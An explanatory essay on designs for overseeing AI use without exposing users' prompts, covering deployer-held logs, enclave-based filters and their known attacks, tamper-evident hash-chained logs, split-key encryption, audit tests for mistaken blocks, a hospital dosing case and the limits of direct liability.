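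Customer checks and metadata logs need not expose prompts to anyone new, provided that model providers and resellers draw the logs from their billing records. Heim and colleagues propose something similar for rented computing power, to complement rules on AI developers, not replace them. With only these records, investigators could trace an account but could not tell a question about ibuprofen from one about poison.

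Two AI companies have recently built something close to logs held by the deployer. In June 2026, with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping business customers' prompts and answers for 30 days, because serious misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. Many regulated companies found this hard to accept, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise. Customers can store the log in their own cloud account under their own encryption keys. Automated systems scan a rolling window of the log for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen credentials, and send any flags to the customer's staff. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn.

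OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar system in which OpenAI learns only the type and severity of an alert. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to share the text. A law could build on either system by requiring deployers to keep such logs for a fixed time and hand them over under a court order. No single company would then hold every hospital's conversations, but a dishonest deployer could delete its own logs.

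A filter confined to a few grave categories could still stop some requests in progress. OpenAI similarly limits human review of its users' chats to threats to someone's life, plans to harm others and society-wide harm. That list would be too broad for a legal mandate, because "plans to harm others" raises the sedative question again. A better list would name subjects that are dangerous whoever asks, such as making a nerve agent. The filter would then let through fraud and most hacking, and would still have to read every request to find the few that matched.

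An agent controlled by the user would protect the user from the model. Flores's draft covers only the seal on each answer and the register used to check it, but a patent disclosure on the IETF's website lists other parts of such an agent, including a gate that delays an answer, a running record of the model's behaviour and storage on the user's side. A parent could install the software for a child, and no company would need to receive the conversations. It would not stop someone seeking help with a poisoning, because that person would switch it off. The design also has to settle whether the user is the parent who pays or the teenager who types, since a teenager asking how to report violence at home needs an agent that won't tell the parent.

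### A filter whose operator cannot read the text

A filter has to read a request, but the people who run it don't. They could run it in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a hardware-isolated area of a chip that can prove to outsiders which code it is running. For a hospital, that would work as follows:

1. The operator gives auditors the filter's code and parameters. The auditors examine them and publish their hash.
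2. The chip loads the filter into the enclave, computes the hash itself and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. The hospital's software checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the two hashes.
4. If they match, the software opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The operator's other machines carry only scrambled text.
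5. The filter decrypts the request and judges it, then either refuses it or passes it to the provider over a second encrypted connection. The operator sees the verdict at most.

Speed is no longer the main obstacle. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the slowdown on Nvidia's confidential chips at under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. Filters tend to be small models, so the higher figure is the relevant one. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that software and settings changes remove most of the slowdown on newer chips.

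Few companies offered the feature in 2026. In May, Ansari found no enclave option in the ordinary model APIs of Amazon, Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and attributed this to product decisions rather than missing technology. In September, the Canadian company Cohere announced a service that hides customer data from Cohere itself. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere plans to publish the software so that auditors can confirm it keeps no logs. Publishing the code matters because, according to *OpenPcc* (2026), outsiders have trouble verifying Google's private AI cloud, whose code is closed.

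Attackers with physical access can break current enclaves. Two attacks disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, use a device placed between a server's memory modules and their slots. They exploit the fact that the chips always encrypt the same data at the same memory address into the same ciphertext. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that fixing this requires new hardware, and that guarded data centres are harder to attack because the attacker has to install the device. Guards offer less protection when the operator employs them, because the operator is who the enclave has to keep out.

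Software can fail too. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that extracts the root of the signing keys from one older generation of AMD server chips without touching the hardware. Before WhatsApp launched its enclave system for AI features, the security company Trail of Bits audited it and found several flaws that broke its privacy promises. Meta has patched all of them. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), any input the chip leaves out of its hash can give an attacker a way in.

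Enclaves also require trust in the chip maker. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* describes them as separating the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it, so a hospital would rely on Intel, AMD or Nvidia instead of the intermediary. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a given model produced an answer, would remove the need to trust the chip maker. But *Cryptographically Verifiable Inference Chain for AI Agent Computational Provenance* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) puts their practical limit at about 100 million parameters, with minutes to hours of computation per answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has more than a thousand times as many parameters.

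A correct hash shows which filter ran, but auditors must test the filter to find out whether it is fair. Every update changes the hash, so a filter that needs weekly fixes also needs weekly audits. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the difficulties of this kind of system. Publishing the filter would let anyone check it, but would also give attackers a copy to practise on.

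### Logs that show tampering

A log is poor evidence if its keeper can quietly edit it. A chain of hashes makes editing visible:

1. The gateway writes an entry for a request, with the time, account and model, and computes the entry's hash.
2. It copies that hash into the next entry before computing the next entry's hash, and continues in this way.
3. If someone later changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the entry after it.
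4. The culprit could recompute all the later hashes. To prevent this, the gateway sends its latest hash every hour to an outsider, such as a timestamping service.
5. An auditor recomputes the chain and compares it with the outsider's copies. A mismatch reveals any change to entries older than the last copy.

Kamimura's *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (2026) distinguishes integrity (no entries were altered) from completeness (no entries are missing). Numbering the entries exposes deletions, but not requests that were never logged. Comparing the log with the provider's bills would be a better check for those. A chain also preserves false entries as well as it does true ones. *AIREP* (2026), a proposed format for records of AI decisions, acknowledges this limit even for records that an outside witness has confirmed.

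A permanent chain can still allow personal data to be deleted, because the chain need not contain any text. The gateway can store each prompt separately, combine it with a long random number, and put only the hash of the two in the chain. Once the prompt and the number are deleted, the hash reveals nothing useful. If the hospital still has both, an investigator can recompute the hash and confirm that the text is genuine.

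The cryptography is old and takes little computation, but in 2026 there was no settled standard for applying it to AI logs. Kamimura's proposal, an Internet-Draft, expired in July. *Mandato* (2026) describes a proxy, designed with Article 12 of the AI Act in mind, that chains its log and has outside services timestamp it. The system is still under construction and has no measured results.

### Split keys and short retention

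Encryption can prevent any single party from opening a content log. In a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the point where a line crosses the vertical axis. Suppose the key is 42 and the line is *y* = 42 + 7*x*. The hospital receives the point (1, 49), a court receives (2, 56) and the privacy regulator receives (3, 63). Any two of them can combine their points to draw the line and find 42. One party alone cannot, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one point reveals nothing about the key.

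Each account should have a new key each day, so that an order about one user on one day doesn't unlock other records. Splitting each key between a court and a regulator is a mature method, but the two could collude, and a government that controls both could unlock the records alone. Users might also evade the scheme. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip for encrypted telephones, with two federal agencies each holding half of every key. Blaze showed the following year that users could keep the encryption while blocking police access.

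Short retention limits what a thief can take at once. If a hospital's staff have 5,000 conversations a day with the assistant, a 30-day log holds 150,000 conversations and a six-month log holds about 900,000. But if a family complains in the third month after a conversation, the 30-day log will no longer contain it. Courts can suspend deletion, as one did for ChatGPT in 2025. *Ephemeral AI Systems That Retain No GDPR Data* (Blake, 2026) also notes that a "delete" button often only hides a chat or queues it for removal within 30 days.

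A provider that stores nothing can still leak prompts. The security company Dragos sent AI providers nearly 2 million bait prompts and exposed three breached providers. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that thieves tested stolen Amazon keys within hours. McDaniel's employer sells tools that keep such secrets out of prompts, but the conclusion that zero retention is a promise rather than a control is sound, because an intruder already inside the system can copy a prompt while the provider is processing it.

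### Rules for the people who run it

Published criteria would let the public see what the filter is meant to block. The law could list the categories, and the operator could publish examples of what is allowed and what is blocked without disclosing the classifier. Adding a category should require a new law, because an official who can add one by sending a letter can also add a political target.

Notice means telling users that a filter, rather than the model, refused their request, and under which category. Appeal is harder because users have to resubmit their text if the operator keeps none, and a nurse at a bedside can't wait for a ruling. Hospitals already let staff override access limits on patient records in an emergency and review the override afterwards. An AI filter could offer licensed professionals the same kind of override, though somebody would have to check who is licensed.

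A ceiling on mistaken blocks needs a test that the operator doesn't write, unlike the question banks that Chinese chatbot companies write themselves. Suppose the ceiling is one harmless request in 1,000. If an auditor runs 3,000 ordinary requests through the filter and it blocks none wrongly, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the true rate is under the ceiling. But a filter that makes half as many mistakes as the law allows would still fail this test more than three times out of four. With 20,000 requests, the auditor could allow up to 12 mistakes. The same filter would then pass about four times in five, while a filter exactly at the ceiling would pass only about one time in 25. Because harmful requests are so rare, the auditor would need to read only the requests that the filter blocked. Each group that matters, such as hospital staff, needs its own test, because a low overall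 error rate can hide a high rate for one group.

Independent auditors need access to the running system as well as its paperwork, and the operator should not be able to choose or dismiss them. An expiry date makes the legislature reconsider the mandate, but it is a weak safeguard on its own. Congress put an expiry date on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the NSA used to collect phone records in bulk, and renewed the section repeatedly before it lapsed in 2020. An expiry date would be a stronger safeguard if the law also required the operator to publish how many harmful requests it had stopped and how many harmless ones it had refused.

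### A hospital assistant under two designs

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant tells a nurse to give a sedative dose ten times too high, and the patient stops breathing. Under a metadata-only design, the log records that the ward's account called a particular model version at 14:02 and received a short answer. Under a filtering design, an outside company reads the question and answer, checks them against its list of grave categories, and stores only its verdict. A wrong dose isn't on the list, so the answer reaches the nurse.

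| What the regulator wants to know | Metadata log only | Content filter that stores no text |
|---|---|---|
| Which model answered, and when? | Yes | Yes, if the verdict records it |
| How many other wards used that version? | Yes | Yes, if the verdict records it |
| What did the nurse ask, and what was the answer? | No | No |
| Did the error come from the question, a hospital document or the model? | No | No |
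| Did a check fail? | No check took place | The filter allowed the answer, which it had no rule to stop |
| Did the system wrongly refuse other nurses? | No | It shows how many refusals, but not which were mistakes |

The filter exposes every clinical question to another company and gives the regulator almost no further information about the accident. To catch the error, it would need the patient's weight and other medicines, and a table of safe doses. The hospital has all of these and could run its own dose check.

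*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists eight things a record must show to reconstruct a wrong answer: why the system gave it, which source, model, memory, permission and tool the system used, who approved the answer, and what changed. The metadata log covers the model and perhaps part of what changed, so the hospital's own records would have to supply the rest. Adding a hash of each conversation to the metadata log would let the regulator check that the hospital had produced the original text, which neither basic design allows.

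### Can a private log still serve enforcement?

The objection is that making a log private enough to be safe makes it too private to be useful. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), partly supports this. He says that in OpenAI's system the provider holds the alert while the customer holds the case. In his view, the system detects misuse but isn't a forensic record, and the customer now has the burden of keeping evidence.

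Leaving the logs with the deployer works well enough when the deployer is honest. A hospital, for example, wants to know why its assistant gave the wrong dose, and a court can punish it for destroying a log it was legally required to keep. But when the deployer is the suspect, it controls the evidence. A chain of hashes can show that the deployer is withholding something, but can't recover it. Investigators would have to rely on metadata, seized computers and whatever the provider kept.

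Private logs also prevent police from searching everyone's prompts for an unknown suspect. That is a real loss to enforcement, but it is also the main protection for people such as nurses and novelists, whose legitimate questions would turn up in the search.

Automated checks inside an enclave would restore some of the lost ability to detect misuse, since they could compare accounts over weeks and release only a flag. If the enclave can release one yes-or-no answer per account per day, it releases 365 bits per account in a year, about enough to encode a 45-letter sentence. But even one bit can do great harm if it reveals whether someone has asked about abortion. Limiting the output therefore protects people only if the rules also specify what the enclave may look for and let outsiders verify that it complies.

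### Would direct liability be enough?

If the law can punish model providers and deployers directly, a separate intermediary may add nothing. This argument is strong for most large providers, which are identifiable companies with money to lose. Regulators have begun to take this approach. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter, the EU's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with model providers and will use its formal powers where those prove insufficient. Direct liability also lets each company choose the cheapest way to prevent harm, and having a second company read the same text will seldom be the cheapest.

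Liability works less well when the damage could exceed what the company owns. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion runs a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. Society's expected loss is $100 million a year, but the firm's is only $1 million, because it can't lose more than it has. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap if insurers were willing to sell it. A private intermediary with similar assets would have the same weak incentive to prevent harm.

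A liability law also needs to require someone, such as the hospital, to keep records of conversations, because the patient's family can't show which company was at fault without them. A provider that fears large penalties may also refuse too many harmless questions, as an intermediary would.

The hardest case is a foreign provider that ignores the law. A customer who buys from it directly will probably bypass a domestic intermediary too. When a domestic reseller sells the foreign model, the reseller already handles every prompt, so the law could put the duties on the reseller.
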